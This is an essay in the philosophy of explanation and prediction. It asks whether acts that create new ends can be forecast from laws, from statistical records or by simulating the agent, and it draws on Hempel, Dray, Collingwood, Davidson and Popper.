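# Can Action That Creates New Ends Be Predicted from Laws, or Only by Simulating the Agent's Reasoning?

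## What is being asked

Most attempts to predict what people will do start from aims the forecaster already knows. If a shopper wants the cheaper loaf or a chess player wants to win, the forecaster works out what someone with that aim will do in the circumstances. But people sometimes act for a purpose they did not have a year earlier, and occasionally for one that nobody had. Philosophers, historians and economists have disagreed for about a century over whether anyone could forecast such an act, and how. Their disagreement is partly real and partly the result of using words like "new", "law" and "predict" in different senses.

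### Ends, and how new they can be

An *end* is what an action is for, as opposed to the means of reaching it. David Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (2008) defines ends descriptively, as the things people do pursue rather than the things they ought to pursue, and this is the sense a forecaster needs. In his example, someone may run two miles for the sake of running (a final end), in order to be healthy (an instrumental end), or because running two miles is one way of getting some exercise (a constitutive end). The run looks the same in each case, but the forecaster has to know what it is for to predict what the runner will do when her knees hurt. She will probably switch to a bicycle if she only wants the exercise, but she may not if she loves running.

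Social scientists usually take final ends as given and ask only how people choose means. Schmidtz thinks people can choose final ends too, and gives the example of Kate, a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but badly wants to settle on something. He calls her goal of settling on something a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate settles on surgery. She then pursues surgery for its own sake, and no longer has the goal of settling on a career because she has achieved it. Someone who knew her at sixteen could have predicted with some confidence that she would pick a career without having any idea which one.

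Kate's end is new to Kate, but thousands of people had wanted to be surgeons before her. It helps to separate three grades of novelty:

- A new means to an old end. A doctor who has always wanted her patients to take their pills starts sending them text messages. Her purpose has not changed.
- A new instance of a familiar kind of end, such as Kate's decision to become a surgeon.
- An end that nobody had represented before, whether as an aim or as a bare possibility, until the deliberation that produced it.

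Only an end that nobody had represented is a *new end* in the strict sense, and the dispute is sharpest there.

How new an end is depends on how it is described. If a doctor's venture is described as "relieving suffering", almost anything she might found is a new means to a very old end. But every end is new if the description is detailed enough, since nobody before her had wanted to open this clinic on this street. The claim that new ends are unpredictable is therefore close to trivial at one level of detail and quite doubtful at another, so anyone who makes it should specify which level they mean.

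*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Agnes Callard, 2018) also adapts a puzzle from Galen Strawson about whether a person can give herself a new end at all. If the new value follows rationally from values she already holds, then it was contained in her old self and she has created nothing. If it has no rational connection to them, then acquiring it is something that happened to her, not something she did. Callard answers that the old self depends on the new one, because a person who aspires to a value takes guidance from the self she is trying to become, whom she understands poorly at first and better as she goes on.

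Callard says explicitly that her account concerns which values justify which, and that it leaves room for an ordinary causal explanation in which the later self grows out of the earlier self's desires and ideas. So it isn't an argument that the change is unpredictable. An end can follow from the state of someone's brain and surroundings even if it doesn't follow from her old values.

In economics, *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism* (Buchanan and Vanberg, 2002) draws a related distinction between *reactive choice*, in which people respond to an outside change, and *creative choice*, which brings into being value or options that did not exist even as a dormant possibility. Farmers who shift crops when the rainfall changes are choosing reactively. The distinction reflects James Buchanan's view of choosing as a process of invention. On Rizzo's (2014) reading, this means that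 a person's preferences are neither given nor stable, and she makes them up in the course of choosing. Creative choice is somewhat broader than adopting a new end, because an entrepreneur who creates a new product from a familiar motive also chooses creatively.

### Laws, and prediction from them

A law is a regularity that is more than an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates the difference with a standard pair of examples. If every member of the Greensbury school board in 1964 is bald, that is an accident and does not explain why any particular member is bald, whereas the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure explains why a particular sample of gas expanded. Philosophers have not agreed on exactly what distinguishes laws from accidental regularities.

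*Prediction from laws* means deriving what will happen from general regularities plus facts about the present. For example, an astronomer can calculate where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. The laws can also be statistical, in which case the conclusion is only probable. If most people with a streptococcus infection recover on penicillin, and John Jones has the infection and has taken penicillin, it follows only that he will probably recover.

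No known laws predict what people do as exactly as Newton's laws predict how objects move. Economists rely on general principles, such as that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk prefers tea to milk), but these fall short of many of the usual standards for a law, and philosophers disagree about whether to call them laws. The name matters less to a forecaster than whether the regularity will continue to hold. It is fairer to count rates and tendencies as laws too, because if laws could have no exceptions, the view that people are predictable from laws would fail regardless of whether people create new ends. But rates and tendencies come from past cases, which someone had to sort into categories that existed at the time.

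### Simulating a mind, and running a copy

People mostly predict one another without consulting statistics. One explanation is the *theory theory*, which holds that they apply a largely tacit body of general knowledge about minds. The rival explanation is *mental simulation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need a store of generalisations about how people think.

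An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* makes the contrast plainer with the example of predicting what you would do if your credit card were missing. On the theory theory, you would apply roughly this principle: if someone believes that something bad will happen unless she acts, wants to avoid it, and sees no worse consequence of acting, then other things being equal she will probably act. It seems more likely that you imagine the card gone and notice what you would do. According to that version, though, simulating another person typically stops short of a decision and shows only which options would attract her, so that some choices would surprise us and others would not. This is a much weaker result than a prediction of what she will do.

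We cannot tell from a correct answer which method produced it. The encyclopedia's current entry describes a hypothetical "Super-Reasoner" called Rosanna, who forms a mental image of a banana by reasoning from detailed knowledge of how vision works, whereas other people would reuse their own visual system. Her image may match theirs, but if simulation is defined as reuse, she has not simulated anything.

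*Running a copy* means predicting a process by carrying out the same computation somewhere else, on paper or in a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one cognitive process can run in quite different physical structures. For example, a brain and a computer can both work out the grammar of a sentence. Whoever runs the copy doesn't have to imagine being anyone or understand why the result comes out as it does. A copy also differs from an ordinary computer simulation, such as a weather model, which works from a body of information about its subject and so is closer to the theory theory.

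### Fixed in advance and known in advance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls the world deterministic if and only if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. This differs from predictability, which means that someone in the world can know beforehand what will happen. Pierre-Simon Laplace made the two easy to confuse when he described, in 1820, an intelligence that knew every force and position and to which "nothing would be uncertain".

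No actual forecaster is in that position, partly because the facts required cover such a large region of space. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary goes out one evening, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay out a little longer. A month earlier, the starlight she noticed was still outside the solar system. To predict what Mary does from the state of the world a month before, a forecaster would have to know that state across a sphere with a radius of one light-month. Even with all the facts, no intelligence that is itself part of the world could have enough computing power to predict the whole future, and in chaotic systems small errors in the starting facts can ruin even a limited forecast. Predictability doesn't require determinism either, since parts of a world without determinism can be highly predictable. If radioactive decay is truly random, nobody can say when a given atom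 will decay, but physicists can predict accurately how much of a gram will be left in a year.

So a decision can have causes even if nobody could have forecast it. People often assume otherwise, either when they infer that a decision was predictable because it had causes or when they infer that it had no causes because nobody could have predicted it.

Everyday causal claims about action are looser than either notion. For example, when Ted sees that the game is on and feels thirsty, he goes to the fridge for a beer, unless the phone rings with bad news or any of an endless list of other things happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether "unless Ted decides not to" belongs on the list. If it does, the regularity is of very little use for predicting what Ted will do.

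Explaining an act afterwards differs from predicting it. Carl Hempel, the philosopher who did most to develop the law-based account of explanation, thought the two tasks were close, because to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected. The historian R. G. Collingwood kept them further apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), he held that to cause someone to act is to give her a motive, and that the historian understands the act through *re-enactment*, by rethinking the thought behind it. The two tasks differ most when the end is new, because someone explaining the act already knows the end and can ask why it appealed to the agent, while someone predicting the act doesn't yet know the end. A persuasive explanation after the fact is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the act.

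### The physician

Suppose a physician will leave her practice next year to found a kind of institution that nobody has yet conceived. Two people try to forecast what she will do. One has records of the ages, specialties, hours and incomes of a thousand physicians, and of what each of them did next. The other is an old friend who has no records and thinks through the situation as the physician would see it.

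Ask them first whether she will leave. Suppose that 40 of the thousand left within two years, and that among those who had recently cut their hours the figure was one in five. The records then give 4 percent, or 20 percent once the forecaster learns that she has cut hers. The friend imagines another winter in that practice, finds it unbearable, and says she will go. The friend may know something that no record holds, such as last week's quarrel with a partner, and may also be mistaking her own impatience for the physician's. Either way there are only two possible answers, both of them happened often in the past, and it hardly matters that the purpose behind the departure is new. (Her leaving would not refute the 20 percent. Only a long run of such forecasts could show whether the records are any good.)

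The next question is what the physician will found. The records list clinics, charities, companies and a leftover category called "other". The forecaster can put a probability on "other" but cannot say what it contains. The friend can get further, perhaps as far as "something for the patients whom no specialty wants", because she can tell what would attract the physician and what would bore her. To name the institution, the friend would have to think of it herself, and then the physician would no longer be the first to have the idea. The same would be true if a copy of the physician were run on a computer, since the idea would occur in the copy before it occurred to her. This is odd but not obviously impossible, and Karl Popper based an argument about future knowledge on a similar point. Whether "something for the patients whom no specialty wants" counts as a correct prediction also depends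 on how specific a description the forecaster and the friend agreed on beforehand, if they agreed on one.

Whether the institution will last five years is again a yes-or-no question, but the forecaster would now do better with records of new organisations than with those of the thousand physicians. The friend has less of an advantage too, because survival also depends on funders, staff, regulators and rivals, and even a perfect understanding of the woman's reasoning covers only her part. Knowing what the institution is for would help both of them, though neither strictly needs to know it.

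Suppose that one in ten of the physicians who leave start something, and that half of what they start survives five years. The chance that this physician will leave and start something that lasts five years is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent. That estimate could be sound even if we knew nothing about what she has in mind. It is a *pattern prediction*, a forecast of the kind, rate or range of outcomes rather than the particular outcome. The term is Friedrich Hayek's, and Buchanan and Vanberg accept such predictions even though they hold that nobody can know today what people will know tomorrow.

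### Three positions

The main positions on action that creates new ends are these:

- It is predictable from laws: such an act is an event like any other, and someone with enough regularities and enough facts could forecast it, with certainty or with a probability.
- It is graspable only by simulation: no set of regularities will yield the act, and only someone who thinks through the agent's situation as the agent does can see what she will do.
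- It is not predictable at all: before the act there is no end yet for anyone to know, so even the most faithful simulation fails.

*Creative Evolution in Economics* is a recent argument for unpredictability. In its model, people create new possibilities as well as respond to them, and an economist observing from inside the same system cannot predict the outcome of a choice. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had made a similar claim about all choices. Buchanan and Vanberg think he generalised too readily, because many people in a market only react to what others have created, and those reactions are predictable within limits.

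Mixed views like theirs are natural. Someone might trust the records to predict whether the physician will leave, trust the friend to predict what would tempt her, and think that no one could predict the institution. Running a copy does not fit neatly under any of the three positions, because it relies on the machine's regularities and reproduces the agent's reasoning but requires neither a law about people nor an act of imagination. Much of the apparent disagreement about "simulation" arises because some speakers mean what the friend does and others mean running a copy.

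The evidence includes conceptual arguments about what it means to know an idea before anyone has had it, proofs about what a predictor can compute, experiments on how well people anticipate one another, and forecasts scored for accuracy. These do not all bear on the same question about the physician. Even if forecasters predict very accurately which doctors quit, we learn almost nothing about whether anyone could have named what this physician would build.

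## Laws and re-enactment in explaining past actions

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether historians need laws to explain why people acted as they did. The argument bears on prediction because Carl Hempel held that a full explanation of an event has the same form as a prediction of it. If he was right, then whenever a historian can fully explain an unprecedented act, anyone who had the same facts and laws beforehand could have predicted it. If historians explain acts in some other way, they might explain an act well without showing that anyone could have predicted it.

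### Hempel's covering laws

Hempel put forward his model in 1942, in "The Function of General Laws in History". An explanation, on this model, consists of:

- Conditions: events of kinds C1, …, Cn happened at certain times and places.
- Laws: whenever events of those kinds happen, an event of kind E happens too.
- Conclusion: an event of kind E happened.

The conclusion must follow logically from the conditions and laws, and there must be reasonable evidence for both. In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), William Dray called this the covering law model, because it explains an event by a law that covers it, and he spent most of the book arguing against it.

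The logic of an explanation from laws is the same whenever someone goes through it, so a person who knew the conditions and the laws the day before an event could have predicted it. Karl Popper, who claimed to have invented this model of explanation, likewise regarded predicting an event and explaining it as two uses of one theory. An explanation that could not have supported a prediction is therefore missing something.

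Historians hardly ever mention laws, and Hempel gave two reasons for this. One was that the laws are too familiar to be worth stating. Popper's example was Julius Caesar's decision to begin a civil war by crossing the Rubicon, the river at the edge of his province. According to Popper, a historian who attributes the decision to Caesar's ambition and energy relies on psychological generalisations so trivial that they would hardly interest a psychologist. Hempel's other reason was that the laws are hard to state precisely without making them false, so historians offer an "explanation sketch", which further research would have to fill in.

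The sketch of Caesar would not have helped a forecaster much. Someone who knew that Caesar was ambitious and energetic could have expected something bold from him, but marching on Rome was only one of his bold options.

Hempel discussed this kind of gap in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), using a slip of the pen reported by Sigmund Freud. Freud had come back from holiday in September to find few patients and a letter from one who would arrive on 20 October. In his notes he wrote "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct September date, and he explained the slip as a wish that the month were already over. Hempel granted, for the sake of argument, a law that anyone with a strong wish who makes a slip will make one that expresses the wish. That law implies only that Freud's slip would express his wish in some form, not that he would write that date in that place. Hempel called this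 a *partial explanation* and thought that many explanations in history were at best partial. Used as a forecast, a partial explanation gives a range of outcomes, which is a pattern prediction.

### Thinking the emperor's thought again

R. G. Collingwood thought that historians who look for laws about how ambitious men behave misunderstand what they need to explain. He distinguished the outside of an event, such as Caesar and his men crossing a river on a certain date, from its inside, in this case Caesar's defiance of Republican law. In his view, a historian who has discovered the thought behind an act already understands why the agent did it and doesn't need a law to explain it.

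Collingwood's *The Idea of History*, published posthumously in 1946, contains a fuller example. A historian reading the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman laws, comes to an emperor's edict. She can translate every word without knowing what the edict was for. To find that out, she has to envisage the situation the emperor was trying to deal with as he saw it. Collingwood then wanted her to treat the problem as her own, consider the possible courses of action and the reasons for each, and reason her way to the one the emperor chose. She rethinks the emperor's reasoning about the problem, but she doesn't have to share his mood or agree with him.

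The agent's beliefs need not be true either. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a man finds it hard to cross some mountains because he is afraid of the devils in them. A historian who replies that the only dangers there are rocks, snow and perhaps wolves has not explained the man's difficulty, because the man had to decide what to do about devils.

This assumes that the historian can have the emperor's own thought, and not just one like it. Collingwood believed that two people can have the same thought, even though they can't have the same headache. Suppose a woman is thinking that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, gets distracted for a few seconds, and then returns to it. It would be odd to say she has returned to a different thought. If a gap of a few seconds makes no difference, Collingwood saw no reason why a gap of two thousand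 years should, so we can think what Euclid thought. *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History* defends a version of this claim on which a thought can persist through time as a single thing. Harold might then have on Thursday exactly the act of thought that Carol had on Wednesday.

A forecaster probably doesn't need such a strong claim. If Harold's thought resembles Carol's closely enough to lead him to the same decision, he will predict her decision just as well. The more serious limitation for a forecaster is that Collingwood's argument is about reviving a thought someone has already had.

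Critics have often worried that re-enactment lets historians make things up. Dray answered that a historian who wants to see a problem as Benjamin Disraeli saw it reads Disraeli's dispatches, letters and speeches. If a letter then shows that Disraeli did not know something she had assumed he knew, she has to start again. Being able to follow a line of reasoning therefore does not prove that it was Disraeli's. The philosopher W. H. Walsh added, against Collingwood, that interpreting such documents takes general knowledge about people. That seems right, so re-enactment depends partly on generalisations even if no law appears in the finished explanation.

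Collingwood wrote that historians have no gift of prophecy and can say only that people's later thinking will start from where they are now, not which way it will go. He did accept that behaviour repeats itself under stable conditions. Feudal barons, for example, behaved in fairly constant ways for as long as feudal society lasted. But that society was itself a product of history, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that a science of mind can have no guarantee that its laws will hold outside the period that supplied its facts. This would allow a good deal of successful forecasting. The thousand physicians of the earlier example all practise in one kind of medical system, and records of how many left may remain a good guide until that system changes. But nobody can predict from such records when somebody will think of something that changes it.

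### A law that covers one case

Dray wanted to keep what was sound in Collingwood but drop the talk of getting inside people's heads. He began by asking which law a historian relies on when she says that Louis XIV died unpopular because he pursued policies that harmed French interests. *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, a chapter of his book, is written as a negotiation between the historian and a logician who is sure that there must be such a law.

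The logician proposes that rulers who harm their subjects' interests become unpopular. The historian says she is not committed to that, because she was talking about these particular policies. The logician revises his law to say that rulers who involve their countries in foreign wars, persecute religious minorities and maintain parasitic courts become unpopular. She replies that it also mattered that people blamed the king himself, and that he failed to buy them off with bread and circuses. The logician adds both conditions to his law. Each revision makes the law harder to deny but reduces the number of rulers who fit it, until it quite possibly covers only Louis.

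Dray thought such a statement was a law only in name. Calling something an empirical law implies that other cases could confirm or refute it. A general statement written to fit one case is not based on experience of other cases. It records how the historian reasoned about Louis and commits her to reasoning the same way about any exactly similar king.

The logician could instead make the law vaguer. Hempel, for example, explained the migration of Dust Bowl farmers to California by the generalisation that populations tend to move to regions with better living conditions. Dray objected that the more general such a statement becomes, the harder it is to think of anything that would contradict it. He also objected to putting "usually" into a law, because a law about what usually happens would have been just as true if Louis had remained popular, and so does not explain why he became unpopular.

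These objections have different consequences for a forecaster. A law that fits only Louis is useless to her, because nobody could have tested it on earlier cases, and the historian found the relevant conditions only by asking what had mattered in Louis's case. But she has no reason to share Dray's objection to laws qualified by "usually". If most kings who lost wars and persecuted minorities died unpopular, she should expect Louis to die unpopular, whether or not the regularity explains anything. So Dray's argument is strong against exact laws of history but does little to undermine statistical forecasting.

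Dray also conceded to the logician that once the list of conditions is long enough, the historian cannot reasonably deny that Louis's unpopularity was predictable from them. But the historian's confidence then rests on her judgement of this one case. To predict it, a contemporary would have needed to recognise which of the countless facts about France belonged on the list.

### The thing to have done

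Dray thought that historians usually explain why one person did something quite differently. In the summer of 1688 Louis withdrew his military threat to Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life and explained it by reconstructing his reasoning. Louis was annoyed with James II of England, who had just refused his help. He also expected a landing by William to start a long civil war, during which Louis could conquer Europe at leisure. England turned out to be more united than he expected.

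Dray called this a *rational explanation*. It shows that the act was the thing to have done, given what the agent believed and wanted. Louis's belief about England was false, but if it had been true the withdrawal would have made sense. The agent need not have recited this reasoning to himself. But a historian has to be able to work through the calculation and see that it leads to the act, so reporting the reasons the agent gave is not enough.

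Sometimes the historian would have done the same thing herself, and needs no extra information to explain the act in this way. More often she has to add something about the agent's circumstances, a mistaken belief, or a purpose or principle she doesn't share. She keeps adding and correcting until the calculation fits the act, a state Dray called equilibrium. He thought she starts from her own ideas of what is reasonable and departs from them only where there is positive evidence that the agent thought differently.

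The general statement behind a rational explanation, which Dray called a *principle of action*, has the form "in a situation of this type, the thing to do is x". Unlike a law, it can still be true when someone acts against it. A metal that does not expand when heated would make the law that all metals do false, but if someone with weak lungs stays in a smoky city, it may still be true that the sensible thing was to leave.

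The word "because" can introduce either kind of explanation. Trevelyan wrote that it was no wonder that King William, with his weak lungs, lived outside smoky London when he could. This might mean that anyone with weak lungs would have done so, or that any sensible person in his position would have. Historians seldom have to say which they mean, but a forecaster does, because on the second reading she also needs to know how often people with weak lungs are sensible.

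### Hempel adds a premise

Hempel replied that Dray had left out the step that does the explaining. Suppose we know that Louis was in a certain situation and that the thing to do in it was to withdraw. We then have grounds for believing that it would have been rational for Louis to withdraw, but no grounds for believing that he did. Hempel therefore proposed this schema, in which A is the agent:

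- A was in a situation of type C.
- A was a rational agent.
- In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do x.
- Therefore, A did x.

A principle about what to do has become a generalisation about what people of a certain sort will do, so the explanation fits the covering law model again. (In a 1963 version, Hempel wrote only that a rational agent will "probably" do x.) He added that the explanation does not depend on whether x really was the thing to do. If Louis was disposed to withdraw in such situations, that explains the withdrawal even if everyone else thinks it foolish.

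Hempel seems to be right about the missing step. People often fail to do what they have good reason to do, so a good reason alone cannot explain why someone acted. Dray partly admits this by relying on what he calls a standing presumption that people act for sufficient reason. He denies that the presumption comes from evidence about particular cases, but a historian who relies on it is still assuming something about how people generally behave.

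It is less clear that Hempel has found a law. If "rational agent" just means someone who does whatever the situation calls for, the generalisation is true by definition, and the word "rational" already includes Dray's judgement about the thing to do. To avoid this, Hempel wanted psychologists to settle who counts as rational by objective tests, much as they do for IQ, and he treated rationality as a large bundle of tendencies to act in certain ways. The generalisation would then be a real claim about people, but probably false as it stands. Hempel himself described how an agent might overlook something he knows, forget part of his aim, or make a slip in reasoning, especially if he is tired or hurried. He suggested treating the rational agent as an idealisation, like the ideal gas of physics. But physicists have further laws that largely account for how real gases depart from the ideal, and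 Hempel had nothing comparable for people.

Dray's objection about single cases also applies here. A "situation of type C" must include the agent's aims, his beliefs, and any moral or religious rules he accepts. If these are fully specified for Louis in the summer of 1688, probably only Louis was ever in that situation. But if they are left general enough to fit other kings, more than one policy will be reasonable. Hempel's premise therefore answers Dray's claim that showing an act to be appropriate is enough to explain it, but not his doubt that any usable explanatory laws exist.

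### Reasons as causes, without strict laws

Donald Davidson showed how one could accept part of each position. Suppose the physician has two good reasons to leave her practice, a quarrel with her partner and a better salary elsewhere, but leaves because of the quarrel. Both reasons make leaving sensible, so something else has to make it true that she left because of the quarrel. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that the best account of this "because" is causal, meaning that the reason for which she acted is the one that caused her to act.

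Davidson agreed that when one event causes another, some law connects them. But the law need not use the words we use to describe the events, so the link between causes and laws does not by itself prove Hempel right. In Davidson's example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The relevant laws concern air pressure and the like, not the pages on which the events were reported. Similarly, a quarrel may cause a resignation although the only strict law that applies describes both as physical events.

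Davidson argued further in "Mental Events" (1970) that there are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain events described in mental terms. When we attribute beliefs and desires to people, we adjust some to keep the whole set reasonably coherent, and no such requirement governs how we measure mass or voltage. Hempel had already noticed part of this problem. If Henry believes that the streets are slushy, he will put on galoshes only if he also means to go out, wants dry feet, and is not in too much of a hurry. What Henry does therefore tests assumptions about his beliefs and his aims together, so an observer can generally keep a mistaken assumption about one by changing an assumption about the other. Hempel thought that good independent evidence about either one often solved the problem in practice, but Davidson thought that the problem ruled out strict laws in principle.

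Davidson allowed rough generalisations about what people with certain aims tend to do. If he is right, the physician's decision has causes, and physical laws may even determine it, but no strict law connects it with her reasons. Whether anyone could predict the decision by working through the physical process is a separate question. Doing so would be closer to running a copy of the physician than to anything Hempel or Dray had in mind.

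The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Collingwood conflicts with Davidson here. On that account, a historian who cites a motive is giving the logical ground of the act, not an inner event that preceded it. This preserves Collingwood's distinction between thoughts and natural events, but it has no obvious answer to Davidson's question about the physician's two reasons.

Karsten Stueber revived the case for re-enactment in *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006). Hempel had allowed that imagining oneself in someone's place is useful for thinking up hypotheses, but denied that it was necessary, because a historian who can't imagine being paranoid can still explain a paranoid ruler's actions from the principles of abnormal psychology. Stueber replied that whether a consideration counts as a reason for someone depends on what else she believes and wants, and that no theory tells us in advance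 which of these other beliefs and desires will matter, so we find out by thinking the matter through ourselves. Psychologists who hold that we predict one another by mental simulation say something similar. Stueber did not think empathy was enough, since a historian who studies people with a very different outlook also needs to learn about that outlook in other ways.

Philosophers disagree about what the controversy achieved. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) blames Hempel's article for "several fruitless decades of debate" about historical explanation. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (2021) finds important arguments in Dray's book but complains that he was so afraid of readmitting covering laws that he left his more fruitful ideas undeveloped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Collingwood, revised in January 2026, suggests that some of these explanations need not compete.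 In Collingwood's example, a car stops on a steep hill. A physicist says that climbing takes more power than driving on level ground, and a mechanic points to a loose cable. Both are right because they are answering different questions. Similarly, a law about physicians who quit and an account of why this one quit could both be right. That would reconcile Hempel and Dray on explanation, but prediction would still depend on which of the two, if either, was available before the act.

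### Reasons beforehand

Often the agent's reasons were known but did not settle what the agent would do. Hempel gave an example in which the agent's beliefs and preferences are completely known. You may draw one ball, as a gift, from either of two urns. One contains platinum and lead balls and the other contains gold and silver balls, both in unknown proportions. You value platinum, gold, silver and lead in the ratio 1000:100:10:1. If you go by the worst possible outcome, you will choose the urn with gold and silver, since silver is better than lead, but if you go by the best, you will choose the one with platinum. Decision theorists have defended rules of both kinds, and Hempel doubted that any single sense of "rational" would decide between them.

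Whichever urn you choose, anyone can explain the choice afterwards by citing the same beliefs and preferences. Before you choose, a forecaster can't predict from those beliefs and preferences which urn it will be. More facts might help. If you learned that one ball in ten in the first urn was platinum, a draw from it would be worth 0.1 × 1000 + 0.9 × 1, or 100.9 on average, which is more than a certain gold ball. Someone who goes by averages would then choose the platinum urn. Knowing that you have usually been cautious in the past would also help. But that is a regularity, so in this case a forecaster who works from reasons needs help from one who works from records.

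Louis's situation in 1688 was similar, though much less is known about it. He wanted England out of the way and a free hand in Europe. These aims gave him a reason to let William sail if he expected a civil war, and a reason to keep William at home if he feared that England and Holland would unite against him. If he had kept up the pressure on Holland, historians would have explained that just as easily. Davidson's general explanation was that what looks afterwards like *the* reason was usually, at the time, one consideration among many. To predict the act, we would need to know how much weight the agent gave each consideration, and an explanation that cites only the reason the agent acted on leaves that out.

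The historian can also use the act itself as evidence, which the forecaster cannot. When a first reconstruction doesn't lead to what Louis did, Dray's historian looks for a further belief or aim that would make it fit. This is reasonable as long as she has independent evidence for what she adds, but she knows what to look for only because she knows which action the calculation must lead to. A forecaster with the same letters in the summer of 1688 could not have told whether she had reached equilibrium.

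Some good explanations don't try to show that the event was to be expected. In *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, another chapter of his book, Dray describes radio listeners who hear that a baseball fielder has caught a ball high up on a twenty-foot fence. They can't see how this is possible until someone tells them that there was a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field and that the fielder ran up the ladder. This explains the catch, although nobody could have predicted it just from knowing about the platform. Dray denied that such cases had anything to do with free will, since a freak snowfall can explain in the same way how an avalanche reached a resort that never gets much snow. Historians often explain unprecedented acts this way, by showing what made them possible, and readers may come away with the impression that the acts were bound to happen.

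New ends add a difficulty that was absent from the urn and Louis examples, where the agent's aims were fixed. Hempel's schema includes the agent's aims in the situation C. Dray's historian reconstructs a calculation of means "toward his chosen end", and for Davidson a reason is a belief together with a desire or other favourable attitude. All three accounts start from an end and work towards an act. If the physician does not yet have the purpose she will act on, nobody can supply that end. The forecaster will probably fall back on her own idea of what a doctor in that position would want, because Dray's procedure departs from that idea only where there is evidence, and the physician cannot yet have written a letter mentioning the new purpose.

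A defender of laws could answer that adopting an end is itself an action, which the physician's earlier aims and experiences might explain. This is a fair reply, but even for Schmidtz's teenager Kate the explanation is only partial, because many careers besides surgery would have satisfied her wish to settle on something. Hempel found Freud's account of his slip partial in the same way. The physician is a harder case because a forecaster cannot even list the ends she might adopt.

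## Arguments that inventions and choices cannot be deduced in advance

Karl Popper thought that we explain events by laws, but he also gave the best-known argument that nobody can predict the course of history. The two views are compatible because a law describes what happens under certain conditions, and in history one of the most important conditions is what people know. If a forecaster can't find out what people will know in fifty years, even an excellent law won't help her much.

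Several economists reached similar conclusions by thinking about choice. Some went further than Popper and held that there is no fact about the outcome to know until someone chooses.

### Popper's argument

Popper put his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By *historicism* he meant any theory that claims to predict human development from the laws, rhythms or trends of history, such as Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out five steps, roughly as follows:

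1. What people know has a strong influence on history, and their knowledge grows.
2. Rational or scientific methods cannot tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that resembles theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails in its main aim.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

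Popper accepted that economists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough's example is a forecast, made in January 2016, that a particular set of tax cuts will lead the American economy to grow by 2 to 3 percent over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. Many economists would be less confident of this than McDonough is. But Popper ruled out predicting that one whole epoch must give way to another.

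Even so, the third step doesn't quite follow from the first two. Discoveries can strongly influence history without much affecting the particular thing someone wants to forecast. From the records of a thousand physicians, we can estimate roughly how many will leave their practices next year, although nobody knows what medical researchers will discover by then. The same records would be much less useful for a forecast covering thirty years. Malthus went wrong by forecasting as if nobody would learn anything useful. If he had predicted only that farmers would find ways to grow more food, he would have been right without knowing any of those ways. Not knowing what people will learn is therefore always a reason for wider margins of error, but only sometimes a reason not to forecast.

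Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* also objects that even if we can't know every important development in advance, we might know some, possibly including the end of capitalism. A defender of Popper might answer that an unforeseen discovery could always save capitalism. That is possible, but he would need a reason to think such a discovery likely, and logic alone can't provide one.

McDonough adds that Marx produced some of the new knowledge himself. Capitalists could read his books, learn what was supposed to bring them down, and change their practices. The forecast would then fail because people had heard it, which is a separate difficulty from predicting inventions.

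### Does predicting a discovery require already having it?

Popper's second step is the important one. He found it convincing because, if human knowledge grows at all, we can't know today what we shall only know tomorrow. He admitted that this reasoning was not a proof, but claimed to have found one. McDonough connects the second step with Popper's belief that the world is less like a clock than like a cloud. But according to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof was meant to show that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, a limit that would apply even to a machine that worked like a perfect clock.

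Otto Neurath, a philosopher and socialist, had already made the simpler point in 1943 that whoever wants to predict a new invention "has to anticipate this invention" (quoted in O'Neill, 2000, *Radical Subjectivism*). He meant inventions in social life as well as in engineering, so his remark covers the physician who founds a new kind of institution. He concluded that we can't predict changes in society the way we predict the positions of the stars.

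Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future. MacIntyre argues that saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it, so nobody can predict a radically new concept before someone has it.

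The Mises Wire article objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because it is impossible to know the answers to questions you don't know the answers to. His remark is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper likewise hasn't shown by logic that people will ever know things we haven't anticipated.

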